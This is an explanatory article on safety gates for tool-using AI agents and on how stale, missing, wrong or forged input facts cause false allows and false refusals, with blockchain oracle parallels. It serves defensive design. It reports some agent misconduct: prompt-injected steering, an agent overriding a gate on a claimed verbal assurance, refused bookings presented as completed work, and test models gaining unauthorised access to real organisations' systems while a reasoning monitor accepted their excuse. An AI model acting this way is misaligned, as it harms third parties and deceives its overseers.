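# Safety gates for AI agents when their input facts are late, wrong or spoofed

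## What a safety gate is and where its facts come from

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by operating other software. The operator gives the model a list of tools, such as a database search, an email account or a bank transfer. The model writes a structured request to use one, the program around the model executes the request and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 such tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. A growing share of them change something in an outside system.

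A safety gate is software between an agent and its tools that allows or refuses each action by a rule. It is needed because a model can choose an action that nobody has authorised. Surapani and colleagues treat the model's output as one input to the decision to allow an action, since hostile text in an email or a web page can steer a model towards something its user never wanted. The gate has to check each action before it happens. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, points out that agents make hundreds of tool calls a minute, far more than a person can review, and that reading the log afterwards cannot undo a bank transfer or a sent email.

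The design of safety gates comes from access control, the branch of computer security concerned with who may do what. *Attribute Considerations for Access Control Systems* (Hu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 2019), a guide for US federal agencies, separates a decision point, which computes whether an action is allowed, from an enforcement point, which requests that decision and acts on it. Its main warning is that confidence in the decision depends on whether the data behind it are accurate, intact and available in time, and this applies unchanged to agents.

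### Rule, request and facts

A gate's verdict is a function of the rule R, the request q and the facts f:

verdict = R(q, f)

For a supplier payment, the request contains the supplier's name, the amount and the destination account. A fact is a statement about the world that the rule uses, such as "the team has 900 dollars left". The agent writes the request, but it should not supply the facts, because a gate that relies on the agent's own budget figure controls very little. Surapani and colleagues warn that a gate without a trusted supply of facts either refuses too much or relies on data from the model it governs.

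Cedar is a language for writing permission rules, with an engine that evaluates them. An application gathers the necessary information and sends the engine a request specifying who wants to do what to which resource, along with any relevant circumstances, such as the time of day. The engine returns Allow or Deny. Because it relies on the application for its information, the engine can apply a rule about group membership correctly and still return the wrong decision if the membership list is out of date.

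A gate that only checks a fixed list of permitted tools needs no facts, but an example in *Sapien* (2026) shows why it fails for general-purpose agents. A call to "send_money" is right when the user has asked the agent to refund somebody, but it is theft when the user has asked for a summary of the inbox. A fixed list must either permit both calls or forbid both. Recent designs therefore give the rule more context. Errico adds the user's original request, the agent's earlier actions and the kinds of data it has read. The framework in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) also includes a record shared among all of an organisation's agents, for instance of which agents have seen which categories of data, since no single agent's history contains that. Each addition lets the gate draw finer distinctions but is another input that can be wrong.

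Every fact has a source, which is the system, sensor or person it first comes from. It reaches the gate through a feed, which is the path from the source to the gate, including any copying, caching and combining along the way. How much information a gate needs from elsewhere depends on where it sits. Surapani and colleagues compare six positions and find a consistent trade-off. A gate close to the model has information about the task but may not have access to the state of the bank account or database that the action will affect. A gate at the account or database can read that state, but often its only information about the task is whose credentials came with the request. A gate in either position therefore still needs facts from elsewhere.

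### The payment agent and the two errors

Consider a company whose agent makes 10,000 supplier payments a month, or about one a minute during working hours. Its gate allows a payment only if all of the following hold:

- the amount fits within the team's remaining budget;
- the destination matches the supplier's verified bank account;
- a human approval of the invoice still stands;
- the supplier does not appear on the sanctions list;
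- no payment freeze is in force.

Even when the company has written this rule correctly, the gate can make two kinds of error. A false allow is when the gate permits an action that the rule would forbid if the facts were right. A false refusal is when the gate blocks an action that the rule would permit if the facts were right. If f\* stands for the true facts at the moment of action, a false allow means R(q, f) = allow while R(q, f\*) = refuse, and a false refusal means the reverse. Both definitions take the rule as given, so a badly written rule is a separate fault.

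Suppose the agent wants to pay an invoice for 700 dollars. The gate's copy of the ledger shows 900 dollars left, but a colleague spent 400 a minute ago, so the true figure is 500. The gate lets the payment through, which is a false allow. If the team has 900 dollars but the gate's copy shows 300, the result is a false refusal. Neither error would change the verdict on a 200-dollar invoice. A fact therefore needs to be more accurate when the request is closer to the rule's limit.

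A legitimate payment meets all five conditions, so a mistake in any one fact can block it. A payment that should be refused often fails only one condition, and then only a mistake in that fact lets it through. The gate reads 50,000 facts a month. If one in a thousand wrongly showed a problem, and the mistakes fell on different legitimate payments, the gate would block 50 legitimate payments a month. False allows would probably be rarer, but they are harder to notice because a fraudster who is paid will not complain as an unpaid supplier would.

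### Five ways a fact fails

Hu and colleagues observe that complacency, error, delay and malice all lead to the same inappropriate access. The gate's builder still has to tell these causes apart, because a defence against one often gives no protection against another.

| Failure | What happens to the fact | In the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Late | It was true at its source but has since changed | Finance declares a payment freeze at 10:00, and at 10:02 the gate is still using the 9:55 copy |
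| Missing | No value reaches the gate | The sanctions-list service does not respond |
| Wrong at the source | The source itself holds a false value | A clerk swaps two digits of the supplier's account number, and the register stores the result as verified |
| Forged on the way | Someone alters or invents it between source and gate | An intruder inserts an approval for an invoice that no manager has seen |
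| Disputed between sources | Two sources give different values | The accounting ledger shows 900 dollars left, and the purchasing system shows 400 |

Of these failures, agent researchers have described lateness most closely. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 on its own. The agent approves a $4,800 claim, but before the money goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200, which requires a senior reviewer. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, but paying the claim now would be a stale authorization, which means acting on a permission after the facts that justified it have changed. The relevant measure is the age of a fact, the time between when it was true at its source and when the gate uses it.

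Comparing records does not reliably expose a late fact. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) describes a gate that checks a signed approval against a digest, or short fingerprint, of the current policy in its own database. The approval and the digest can match while both are out of date. Wang therefore claims only a conditional guarantee. If the approval was sound, the gate tracks everything the policy depends on, and its observations are current and faithful, then the gate's answer agrees with what a full review at that moment would have decided.

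Software often hides missing facts, which should otherwise be the easiest failure for a gate to handle because it can detect that a value is absent. In a test from *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a program had to place 1,300 kilowatts of demand across several facilities, but one facility's record was missing. The baseline version treated that facility's capacity as zero and reported a 200-kilowatt shortage without evidence. The same report was correct in a companion case, which differed only in that someone had verified that the capacity was zero. A gate makes the same mistake when it treats an unanswered sanctions query as "no match found", but the result is more dangerous because the gate could then allow a prohibited action.

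The distinction between data that are wrong at the source and data forged in transit comes from research on blockchains. Caldarelli (2022), in *Formalizing Oracle Trust Models for Blockchain-Based Business Applications*, notes that a sound delivery system may carry data that were false from the start, and that a malfunction or deliberate tampering may affect true data in transit. A digital signature can expose the tampering but not the clerk's swapped digits, which arrive with a valid signature.

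A dispute can arise without two databases, when an agent's summary conflicts with the facts extracted from a document. In an underwriting example from Bhadane and colleagues, a document parser records three separate exceptions to the insurer's guidelines, and the agent summarizes them as "one material issue". If the system keeps only the summary, it has no record of the dispute or of the evidence that would have settled it. Their design therefore stores the extracted facts and the agent's assertion as different types of record.

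These failures differ in how visible they are. Engineers of distributed systems, in which many machines cooperate, have long made a similar distinction. *The Security Reference Architecture for Blockchains* (Homoliak, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2019) contrasts fail-stop failures, where a machine halts or malfunctions so obviously that the other machines can detect it, with Byzantine failures, where it may do anything. A fact correctly reported as missing resembles a fail-stop failure, but a late, false or forged fact usually looks like any other fact. Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their gate. It can establish that the required evidence is present, where it came from and whether it agrees with the rest of the record, but it leaves the question of whether the evidence is correct to a person.

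### The oracle problem

Smart contracts have faced the same difficulty for longer, with large sums at stake. A smart contract is a program that moves money when its conditions hold. It is stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers, called nodes, keep in identical copies. Homoliak and colleagues explain that all the nodes that maintain the ledger's state validate each transaction.

For the copies to stay identical, every node must get the same result from the same program. The Ethereum project's guide *Oracles* describes a contract that fetches the current exchange rate from a website. The rate changes from moment to moment, and the site might go offline or be hacked, so nodes running the same code would get different answers and could no longer agree on the state of the ledger. Contracts therefore work only with data already on the blockchain.

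An oracle is a service that supplies outside facts to a smart contract. Typically, a program outside the blockchain collects the fact and submits it in a transaction, which stores it on the ledger. Every node then reads the same value and gets the same result.

This ensures that the nodes agree on the number, but not that the number is true, because they don't check the exchange rate themselves. Caldarelli calls the oracle's position a privilege, since it can put data on the blockchain without the general acceptance that ordinary transactions need. The oracle problem is that users of a system designed so they need not trust anyone still have to trust whoever supplies its facts. *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (2025) notes that even a bug-free contract depends on an exchange rate from an oracle whose reliability nobody can ensure.

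A lending contract cannot sue a borrower who disappears, so it holds an asset as collateral until the borrower repays. According to Smith + Crown's *Oracle Problem*, some of these contracts use outside prices to check that the collateral is still adequate and may automatically sell it (liquidation) when it is not. A wrong price can therefore trigger the sale of collateral that is still adequate.

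A contract might limit each debt to 80 percent of the value of its collateral. A borrower deposits 10 ether, the currency of Ethereum, at a price of 2,000 dollars each, and borrows 12,000 dollars. The collateral is worth 20,000 dollars, so the limit is 16,000 dollars and the loan is within it. Liquidation becomes due if the price falls below 1,500 dollars, because the debt then exceeds 80 percent of the collateral's value.

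If the oracle reports 1,400 dollars while the market stays at 2,000, the contract sells the collateral of a borrower who has done nothing wrong. This is a false allow, because the rule would have forbidden the sale at the true price. If the oracle reports 4,000 dollars instead, the limit rises to 32,000, and a borrower can take that amount against collateral worth 20,000 and never repay it. The lenders then lose 12,000 dollars. A late price also does harm. If the market drops to 1,400 while the contract still reads 2,000, the contract fails to make a liquidation that the rule requires.

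People exploit such gaps. *Mapping Microscopic and Systemic Risks in TradFi and DeFi* (2025), a literature review, notes that a shrewd trader can profit from any price that a contract receives late or wrong. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that 41 oracle manipulation attacks caused over $400 million in losses in 2022.

### How far the comparison carries

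Once a fact arrives, a lending contract and an agent's gate both apply a fixed rule to it, and an action that is hard to reverse follows within moments. Xiong, Liu and Li (2026), in *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi*, count execution without human intervention among the defining traits of a smart contract, and warn that lending and liquidation will go ahead on an erroneous price. The payment agent's gate would likewise release a transfer on an erroneous budget. Both systems also place similar demands on the supplier of facts. *Oracles* lists correctness, so that bad data do not trigger an action, and availability, so that absent data do not block one. Correctness guards against false allows, and availability guards against false refusals.

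The agent's gate has some advantages. It runs on one company's computers and doesn't have to keep thousands of nodes in agreement, so it can query the ledger or the bank directly when it makes a decision. It can also wait, since Errico gives the rule five possible outcomes, including deferring the action and asking a person for approval.

The most important difference puts the gate at a disadvantage, because its facts generally lack independent sources. Dozens of exchanges publish a price for ether, so an oracle can collect many quotations, discard the odd ones and take the middle value. A team's remaining budget is recorded in a single authoritative ledger, and every other copy derives from that ledger. The same is true of approvals and payment freezes. The sanctions list is public, but only the issuing government can say who is on it, and commercial copies add no independent knowledge.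 The supplier's bank account comes closest to having two sources, since both the supplier and its bank can confirm it. Hu and colleagues distinguish an authoritative source from an intermediary that repackages what the source provides. Asking three intermediaries may help when one of them is offline, but if the ledger is wrong, all three will repeat the error. *Oracles* makes the same point about oracle nodes that draw on a single source.

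For private facts, the better parallel in the blockchain literature is Caldarelli's study of an Italian dairy cooperative that used a blockchain to prove the origin of its products to customers worried about counterfeits. No market quotes the origin of a cheese, and the cooperative had an obvious interest in what was recorded. The project therefore recorded only products whose origin had already been confirmed by an outside certification body over which the cooperative had no authority. Customers still had to trust that body, but it had a long track record and less reason to lie than the cooperative. The payment agent's gate is in a similar position because it has to rely on one record for its budget and one for its approvals. Its reliability therefore depends heavily on who can write to those records and how their contents reach the gate.

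## Listing the facts a gate depends on

Building a gate starts with an inventory of its facts, because nobody can limit a fact's age or check its origin without knowing that the rule depends on it. The builder breaks each rule into its conditions and writes down every value the gate needs to evaluate them. For each value, the inventory records:

- the source;
- every step of the feed, traced backwards from the gate;
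- who can write to it, at the source or at any step on the way;
- how fast it changes;
- what a false allow costs;
- what a false refusal costs.

### From rules to facts

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* provides a starting point for listing the facts a gate depends on. It marks which of four inputs each of eight example rules uses: the agent's identity, its earlier steps, the proposed action and the record shared among agents. This separates the rules a gate can evaluate once, before a task starts, from those it must evaluate at every action.

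An inventory needs more detail. One of the eight rules lets an agent work only during permitted hours, and its only listed input is the agent's identity, although the rule also needs the current time. A builder who copied that entry would leave the clock off the list. The gate would also check the hours only at the start, so an agent that began at 17:55 could keep working past an 18:00 cutoff. Another rule scores an outgoing message by the sensitivity of the data the agent has read. That score depends on the data being labelled correctly, and each label is a fact that can be wrong.

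The payment agent's budget condition also depends on more than one fact. The "900 dollars left" is the team's limit minus the spending in the ledger, and looking up either number requires identifying the invoice's team. The result is too high whenever payments are on their way to the bank but not yet in the ledger.

Tracing the feed backwards means asking where each value came from until the answer is a person, sensor or institution with first-hand knowledge. The gate reads the supplier's bank account number from the supplier register, where a clerk typed it after the supplier announced it by email. Anyone who can send that clerk a convincing email can therefore change the number without a password to the register.

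### The payment agent's inventory

The entries below are plausible ones for the imaginary company. A real company would have to trace its own.

| Fact | Source | Feed | Who can write to it | How fast it changes | Cost of a false allow | Cost of a false refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining budget | Accounting ledger | Ledger, reporting copy, gate | Finance staff, the purchasing system, the agent through its own payments | Every few minutes | The team overspends, and finance corrects it later | One supplier waits |
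| Supplier's bank account | The supplier | Email, clerk, supplier register, gate | Clerks, register administrators, anyone who can deceive a clerk | Once in several years | The whole payment may go to a thief | One supplier waits until someone corrects the register |
| Approval of the invoice | The responsible manager | Approval system, message queue, gate | Managers, administrators of the approval system | Once or twice per invoice | The company pays for something nobody accepted | The manager has to approve again |
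| Sanctions status | The issuing government | Official list, screening service, name matching, gate | The government, the screening company | Irregularly and without notice | An illegal payment and possibly a fine | An innocent supplier with a similar name goes unpaid |
| Payment freeze | The head of finance | Settings page, gate's copy | Finance staff, system administrators | A few times a year | Payments continue during an emergency | All payments stop |

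The company needs both columns to decide how old each fact may be, because speed of change alone does not show which facts need the most care. The budget changes all day, but an overspend of a few hundred dollars is easy to correct. A freeze is rare, but the agent pays about one invoice a minute, so a copy of the freeze status that is five minutes old could let about five payments through after finance has ordered a stop.

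The agent is listed as one of the writers of its own budget because each payment it makes reduces the balance available for the next. If two $500 payments arrive together, the gate can check each against the same $900 balance and approve both. The reference implementation in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* may similarly miss violations when many agents act at once, because copies of its shared record synchronize after a delay.

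### Data quality as a checklist

Research on data quality offers a checklist of ways each fact could fall short. Wang and Strong (1996), in *Beyond accuracy*, defined data quality as fitness for use by the people who use the data. They collected 179 attributes of data quality from 137 people who had used data at work, then asked a larger group to rate the importance of 118 attributes. They received 355 usable replies. Respondents rated accuracy and correctness highest, but considered most of the other attributes important too. The resulting framework covers the data themselves, their suitability for the task, how clearly they are represented and how easily users can get them. IBM's *What are data quality dimensions?* notes that organisations now commonly use six to twelve dimensions and that there is no universal standard.

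Fitness for use means that the same data can be good for one purpose and bad for another. A ledger copy that refreshes overnight may suit a monthly report, but it is useless to a gate that releases a payment every minute. For the payment agent, the main dimensions lead to these questions:

- **Accuracy:** Does the register contain the account number that the supplier actually gave?
- **Timeliness:** Would a new payment freeze reach the gate before the next payment?
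- **Completeness:** Does the ledger include payments that are still on their way? Wang and Strong mention a New York bank whose credit-risk database was only 60 percent complete, so anyone using it had to double-check.
- **Uniqueness:** Does each supplier have exactly one entry? One manufacturer in their paper could not find all its sales to a single customer because that customer had many different numbers. A supplier with two entries might have its current account under one and an old account under the other.
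- **Interpretability:** Is the budget in dollars or thousands of dollars, and does "verified" mean that somebody telephoned the supplier?
- **Accessibility:** Can the gate obtain the value at the moment it must decide?

These dimensions don't account for an adversary. Wang and Strong's original list of 179 attributes includes "security", "corruption" and "traceable", but these describe the data, not a person with a reason to falsify it. An accidental error rarely changes the one fact that is blocking a bad payment, whereas a fraudster targets that fact. A forged approval can also score well on the checklist, since it may be recent, complete, clear and easy to obtain. The inventory therefore needs its column on who can write to each fact, which comes from security rather than data quality.

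### What wrong facts do to a gate

In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), Zhang, Kweon and Han measured how far a gate's performance depends on its facts. Their agent worked through a procurement project with steps such as selecting a vendor and placing an order. The facts were the state of each step, which could be to do, blocked by unfinished steps, done or cancelled. Over 44 turns, a scripted user asked for steps out of order, changed the plan midway and set traps, such as mentioning a finished step again without ordering a repeat. An episode succeeded only if the agent carried out every required step the right number of times, and no others. A program, not a language model, checked this by matching the agent's booking lines exactly.

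Zhang and colleagues varied how the state reached the agent while keeping the model and the projects the same. The scores below are for the open model Qwen3-235B, without step-by-step reasoning, on 128 ten-step projects.

| Method | What the agent receives | Share of episodes that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The plan and the conversation so far | 0.38 |
| Checklist | The same, plus a correct list of every step's state at each turn | 0.55 |
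| Directive | The transcript, plus an instruction for the current request, such as not to redo a finished step | 0.84 |
| Enforcement gate | The directive, plus software that refuses any booking the state forbids | 0.98 |

An accurate record helped less than expected because the agent did not always act on it. In one episode, the agent replied that the checklist marked a step as done, then booked the step again. Directives worked better but, unlike the gate, still depended on the agent obeying them. Even a simple program that tried to book every request scored 0.99 with the gate in place. The gate's score therefore mainly measures whether its facts are right.

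The gap between the methods depends on the model. With reasoning switched on, the same model scored 0.80, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.95. Without reasoning, a more lenient scoring that doesn't penalize an agent for quoting a booking code while declining the work gave directives 0.90 and the gate 0.98, a narrower gap that was not statistically reliable. A stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning, succeeded in all 32 of its episodes from the transcript alone once the plan said that each step should happen only once. A capable agent may therefore need the gate less for honest mistakes of this kind, but a gate can still fail if it is given bad facts.

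Zhang and colleagues then corrupted the gate's state in fifteen-step projects by randomly flipping "done" marks and deleting prerequisites. In the mildest setting, an error rate of one in a thousand for each step at each turn caused about 0.8 corruptions per episode, and success fell from 0.98 to 0.72. Success fell to 0.41 with 1.9 corruptions per episode and to 0.06 with 6.5. With 1.9, the gate did worse than a correct checklist that the agent could ignore, which scored 0.54 on the same kind of project.

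Some errors did much more damage than others. In episodes with just one corruption, which came from the two lower corruption rates, a false "done" mark ruined 12 of 12, a lost "done" mark ruined 7 of 14, and a deleted prerequisite ruined none of 16. Deleting a prerequisite makes the gate too permissive, which presumably did no damage here because it matters only if the agent tries to carry out the step that had the prerequisite too early.

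At those two rates, the agent missed 56 steps because it obeyed a false instruction that the step was already done or blocked, and only 20 because the gate refused its booking. Most of the harm would therefore not have appeared in a log of refusals. If a fact also goes into the agent's instructions, the inventory should list that second use.

The list should also note whether the company could rebuild each fact from another record. The corruption had not touched the log of accepted bookings, and Zhang and colleagues calculated that rebuilding the "done" marks from it would have corrected 409 of the 417 decisions the corruption had changed. The log could not restore deleted prerequisites, because it recorded completed work and not the plan.

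The gate's version of the plan also contained errors that nobody had introduced deliberately, since a language model had extracted it from the user's text. Across 1,280 episodes with the gate, the agent missed 68 steps, 35 of them because the gate's plan wrongly showed a step as blocked. In 15 of those 35 cases, a cancelled step was still listed as a prerequisite, so the later step could never begin. A simple check for missing codes, cancelled prerequisites and circular dependencies flagged every episode with such a block, without access to the correct plan.

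### Matching a request to the right fact

A gate whose facts are all true can still use the wrong one. In these experiments, a separate call to the language model matched each request to a step in the plan. When another model reworded the requests, the share of correct matches fell from 100 to about 98 percent, but success with the gate fell from 1.00 to 0.78. Success with directives fell from 0.92 to 0.58, while the transcript and checklist methods showed no reliable change. Most of the mismatches came from one phrase, "the major equipment acquisition", which the matcher assigned to a neighbouring equipment step. The agent then obeyed the gate's message that the work was done or blocked.

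The payment agent faces the same risk when it matches a supplier's name on an invoice to an entry in the register. Two companies with similar names may both have correct, verified accounts, and if the gate looks up the wrong entry, it will approve a payment to the wrong company. The match therefore needs its own row in the inventory. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a gate display the step it has identified and ask the user when it cannot identify one. Their gate did not ask, and in 32 of 111 deliberately ambiguous requests it let the agent book one of two permitted steps without finding out which the user meant.

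Refusals can mislead people too. The gate originally reported a refusal to the agent only at the next turn, after the agent had replied to the user. With the smaller model Qwen3.6-35B, 70 of 86 refused bookings looked like completed work in the conversation. When the gate reported the refusal within the same turn, none of 89 did, and the success rate was essentially unchanged. For the payment agent, an assessment of false refusals should include the risk that the agent tells a supplier that money is on its way when it is not.

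### Records and judgements

A gate's usefulness also depends on whether its facts are records or judgements. Zhang and colleagues tested a gate on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline. The gate compared each proposed change with the airline's policy and the current booking database. It raised the share of tasks that Qwen3-235B completed from 39% to 54% and cut rule-breaking changes from 26 to zero. Qwen3.6-35B showed no measurable gain because it rarely broke these rules. Its mistakes were mostly wrong details in otherwise permitted actions, such as the wrong flight.

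In another version of the airline test, the agent received a warning that it could override by repeating the request. Eight rule-breaking changes went through this way. In one, the agent cancelled an ineligible booking because it relied on a claim in the conversation, a supposed verbal assurance from a colleague, instead of the fact in the database.

On PM-Bench, an agent did worse with a gate that depended on a language model's judgement of whether a task was due. The benchmark simulates a week in which the agent must notice when each of 81 planned tasks becomes due, from a cue in a story, a clock reading or a hidden channel that it has to query. Qwen3.6-35B recognised only 37 percent of the due tasks, and the gate refused about 22 selections per run, 17 of them correct. The score, which penalises both missed tasks and wrong selections, fell from 0.63 with the transcript alone to 0.55 with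 the gate. Showing the agent a checklist raised the score to 0.72. A gate that refused only tasks already recorded as done or cancelled scored 0.66.

The inventory should mark which values are records and which are a model's judgement. An approval in the payment system is a record, but a model has to judge whether a manager's email amounts to approval, and if it judges wrongly, the gate will enforce the mistake. Sanctions status is also partly a judgement, because a person or program must decide whether a supplier is the person or company on the list.

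These experiments cover a narrow range of conditions. The main episodes came from one generator in two domains, procurement and software releases, and every script had a single cooperative user. The tools in the tool-based version never failed. The tasks included no budgets or expiring permissions, and Zhang and colleagues did not test forged instructions. The corruptions were random, whereas an attacker would choose the most useful one. The exact scores therefore cannot predict how often the payment agent's gate would fail, but the experiments do show that a few wrong facts can cancel the benefit of a correct rule.

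### Assumptions that nobody listed

An inventory built only from a gate's rules misses assumptions that no rule mentions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described such a case in its September 2026 assessment of four incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

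The test environment's isolation was a fact like those in the payment agent's table. Its source was the network configuration, and it reached the model through a test partner, Anthropic and a sentence in a prompt. An earlier account, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), traces the error to a misunderstanding between the company and its partner, neither of which knew about the open connection until a later review. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

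The false statement was only part of the cause. The first account largely accepted that the models had believed the simulation was real, but the September assessment concluded that their reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. One model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. The prompts also left out a second necessary fact, which was what systems were in scope.

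The same false belief could also cause a safeguard to fail. Anthropic later tested new monitors on the incidents. One type, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious case because it accepted the model's argument that the environment was simulated. Such a monitor cannot independently check a fact that it takes from the agent.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its new practices require testers to verify that configuration before every evaluation and to state in each prompt what is in scope. They also replace claims such as "You do not have internet access" with instructions such as "You should not access the internet", which remain valid even if someone has left a connection open and made the claim false.

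The payment agent's gate protects the company only if every payment passes through it, and the agent could bypass it by finding another set of bank credentials. A trial version of the agent is harmless only if it connects to a test bank. Both assumptions belong in the inventory, each with a named person responsible and a way to check it. For the trial version, a program could try to connect to the live bank's payment system before each run, without sending a payment, and cancel the run if the connection succeeds.

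## Deciding how old a fact may be

The inventory records how fast each fact changes and the consequences of a mistake about it. From these two entries, the builder can work out how old the fact may be when the gate uses it and choose a method that keeps its age within that limit.

Three delays add to a fact's age by the time the agent acts on it. Many gates poll, meaning they fetch the current value from the source at fixed intervals and use it until the next fetch. Each value also takes time to reach the gate, perhaps through a reporting copy and a message queue. More time passes between the gate's decision and the action, for example when an approved payment waits for the bank's next batch. Polling more often shortens only the first delay, so the builder has to measure all three.

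### The chance that a fact is stale

If a fact changes at random moments, *r* times an hour on average, the chance that it stays the same for *a* hours is e^(-ra). A copy that is *a* hours old is therefore stale with probability 1 - e^(-ra).

Now suppose the gate polls every T hours and each answer takes d hours to arrive. An answer is d hours old on arrival and d + T hours old when the next one replaces it. A payment request can come at any point in this cycle, so the age of the copy is equally likely to be anything from d to d + T. Averaging e^(-ra) over that range gives e^(-rd)(1 - e^(-rT))/(rT), and therefore:

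chance that the copy is stale = 1 - e^(-rd)(1 - e^(-rT))/(rT)

For a fact that rarely changes, the chance that the copy is out of date is close to r(d + T/2), where r is the rate of change and d + T/2 is the average age of the copy.

For example, finance changes the payment freeze setting twice a month, once to declare a freeze and once to lift it. The gate polls the setting every hour, and the answer takes five minutes to arrive. A month has about 730 hours, so the rate of change r is 2/730 per hour, the polling interval T is 1 hour and the delay d is 1/12 of an hour. The gate's copy is therefore stale about 0.16 percent of the time.

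An error rate of 0.16 percent means 16 wrong decisions in 10,000 payments. If the agent paid evenly around the clock, the gate would wrongly allow about 8 payments after finance declared the freeze and wrongly refuse about 8 after finance lifted it. But the company's agent makes about one payment a minute during working hours. If the freeze begins during the working day, the gate wrongly allows about 35 payments on average and 65 at worst.

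If each payment then waits w hours before it goes out, the formula uses d + w instead of d. With an overnight wait of 12 hours, the chance that the freeze has changed before the money moves rises to 3.4 percent. Polling every minute instead of every hour would lower it only to 3.3 percent.

### Why the average misleads

The 0.16 percent is low because finance rarely changes the freeze, and it is a poor measure of how quickly a change reaches the gate. If finance declared a freeze once in ten years, the copy would almost never be stale, yet 35 payments would still pass in the first emergency. The remaining budget, by contrast, changes about every five minutes in working hours, so a copy on the same hourly schedule would be stale 97 percent of the time. Most of those errors would be harmless if most invoices were well below the limit.

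The formula also assumes that changes are independent of the agent's work. But finance may declare a freeze because fraudulent invoices are arriving, and the agent's own payments reduce the budget.

For a dangerous change, a better measure is the number of actions that can still happen after it. At v actions an hour, this is at most v(d + T + w). If a company makes one payment a minute and will accept no more than three after a freeze, the three delays must total less than three minutes. If the answer takes five minutes to arrive, the company can't meet that limit by polling more often.

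Communications engineers have developed several measures of freshness. Age of information is the time since the source produced the newest value that the receiver holds. *Minimizing the Age of Incorrect Information for Unknown Markovian Source* (2022) argues that this measure ignores whether the value is still correct. Age of incorrect information is zero while the receiver's copy matches the source, and otherwise it is the time since they began to differ. *Version Innovation Age and Age of Incorrect Version for Monitoring Markovian Sources* (2024) defines it formally. If the gate holds a copy from 9:55 and finance declares a freeze at 10:00, then at 10:02 the age of information is seven minutes and the age of incorrect information is two minutes.

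*How Far Back in Time a Digital Twin Reflects the State* (2026) adds the age of staleness, which is how long ago the copy's current value was last correct. Suppose the true budget falls from 900 dollars to 500 at 10:00 and to 300 at 10:10, while the gate's copy changes from 900 to 500 at 10:12. At 10:15 the copy has been wrong for 15 minutes, but its age of staleness is five minutes, because 500 was the true budget until 10:10.

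A running gate can calculate only the plain age of information, which it gets from the value's timestamp. The other measures require the true value, so the builder can use them only afterwards, by comparing the source's history with the gate's log. The timestamp must record when the value was true at the source. If a cache replaces it with the time it stored its copy, an old value looks new.

### Polling and pushed updates

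Polling at least gives a predictable delay. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) tested a broker that carries out agents' changes to cloud systems and polls a revocation service every five seconds. After a revocation, the broker took 2.6 seconds on average, and at most 5.2 seconds, to start refusing every request. These times fit the formula for a short transit time, since the average wait is half the polling interval.

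A source can instead push each change to the gate as it happens. This removes the polling interval, but the update can still take a long time to arrive. Microsoft's login system, Entra, uses this approach. When someone signs in, their program receives an access token, a signed digital pass that services such as Exchange email accept for one hour by default. If an administrator disables the account, an ordinary token still works until it expires. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*, the company tried shorter lifetimes, but they made the service less reliable and less pleasant to use without eliminating the risk.

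Entra now pushes critical events, such as a disabled account or a changed password, to the services themselves, which can then reject a token early. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) dates the general release to January 2022. The delay depends on the fact:

| Change | Delay that Microsoft states |
|---|---|
| User moves to a forbidden network address | None |
| Administrator disables an account or revokes its sessions | Near real time as a goal, up to 15 minutes in practice |
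| Administrator changes an access policy or a group's members | Up to one day, or two hours for some policy updates |
| Administrator re-enables an account just after disabling it | Typically 15 minutes in SharePoint and Teams, 35 to 40 in Exchange |

The last row describes false refusals, since the services keep out a user the administrator has already readmitted. The payment agent would make 15 payments after a freeze if the delay were 15 minutes, and several hundred if it were one day.

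Because events now end access early, Microsoft extended the tokens' lifetime to as much as 28 hours for programs that support the mechanism. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) calls this reasonable if all applications support it, but warns that longer lifetimes aren't necessarily good. If a revocation message is lost, the permission lasts until it expires, so a shorter lifetime ends access sooner.

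Delivery of the message alone does not show that a revocation has taken effect. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) sets a stricter standard for gateways between agents and their tools. It requires a receipt from every gateway on a declared list and independent observations of what the tools then do. A company with four copies of its payment gate could apply this standard by collecting four confirmations of a freeze, then sending each gate a test payment that it should refuse.

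### Heartbeats and silence

When a gate relies on pushed updates, silence can mean that nothing has changed or that the feed has broken. Price oracles use two settings to limit this ambiguity.

Writing a price to a blockchain incurs a fee. Chainlink's *What Is a Deviation Threshold?* explains that the company's oracle nodes therefore watch the market continuously but write a new price when it has moved from the last recorded one by a set amount, called the deviation threshold. A timer, called the heartbeat, also triggers an update even if the price has barely moved. Chaos Labs' *Push Price Oracles* gives the example of a bitcoin feed with a threshold of 1 percent and a heartbeat of one hour. A rise from 29,300 to 29,750 dollars, about 1.5 percent, triggers an update. If the price stays at 29,300, the feed reports the same figure again after an hour.

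On this feed, a 50-minute-old price is normal and, if the nodes are working, should be within about 1 percent of the market. If an hour passes without an update, something is wrong. Immunefi's bug report *latestRoundData call may result stale* explains that when the nodes cannot submit a price, no new round starts, and a contract that does not check the time keeps using the old value. Chainlink therefore tells developers to check when the price was last updated. A sensible age limit is slightly longer than the heartbeat, because a shorter one would reject good prices whenever the market was calm.

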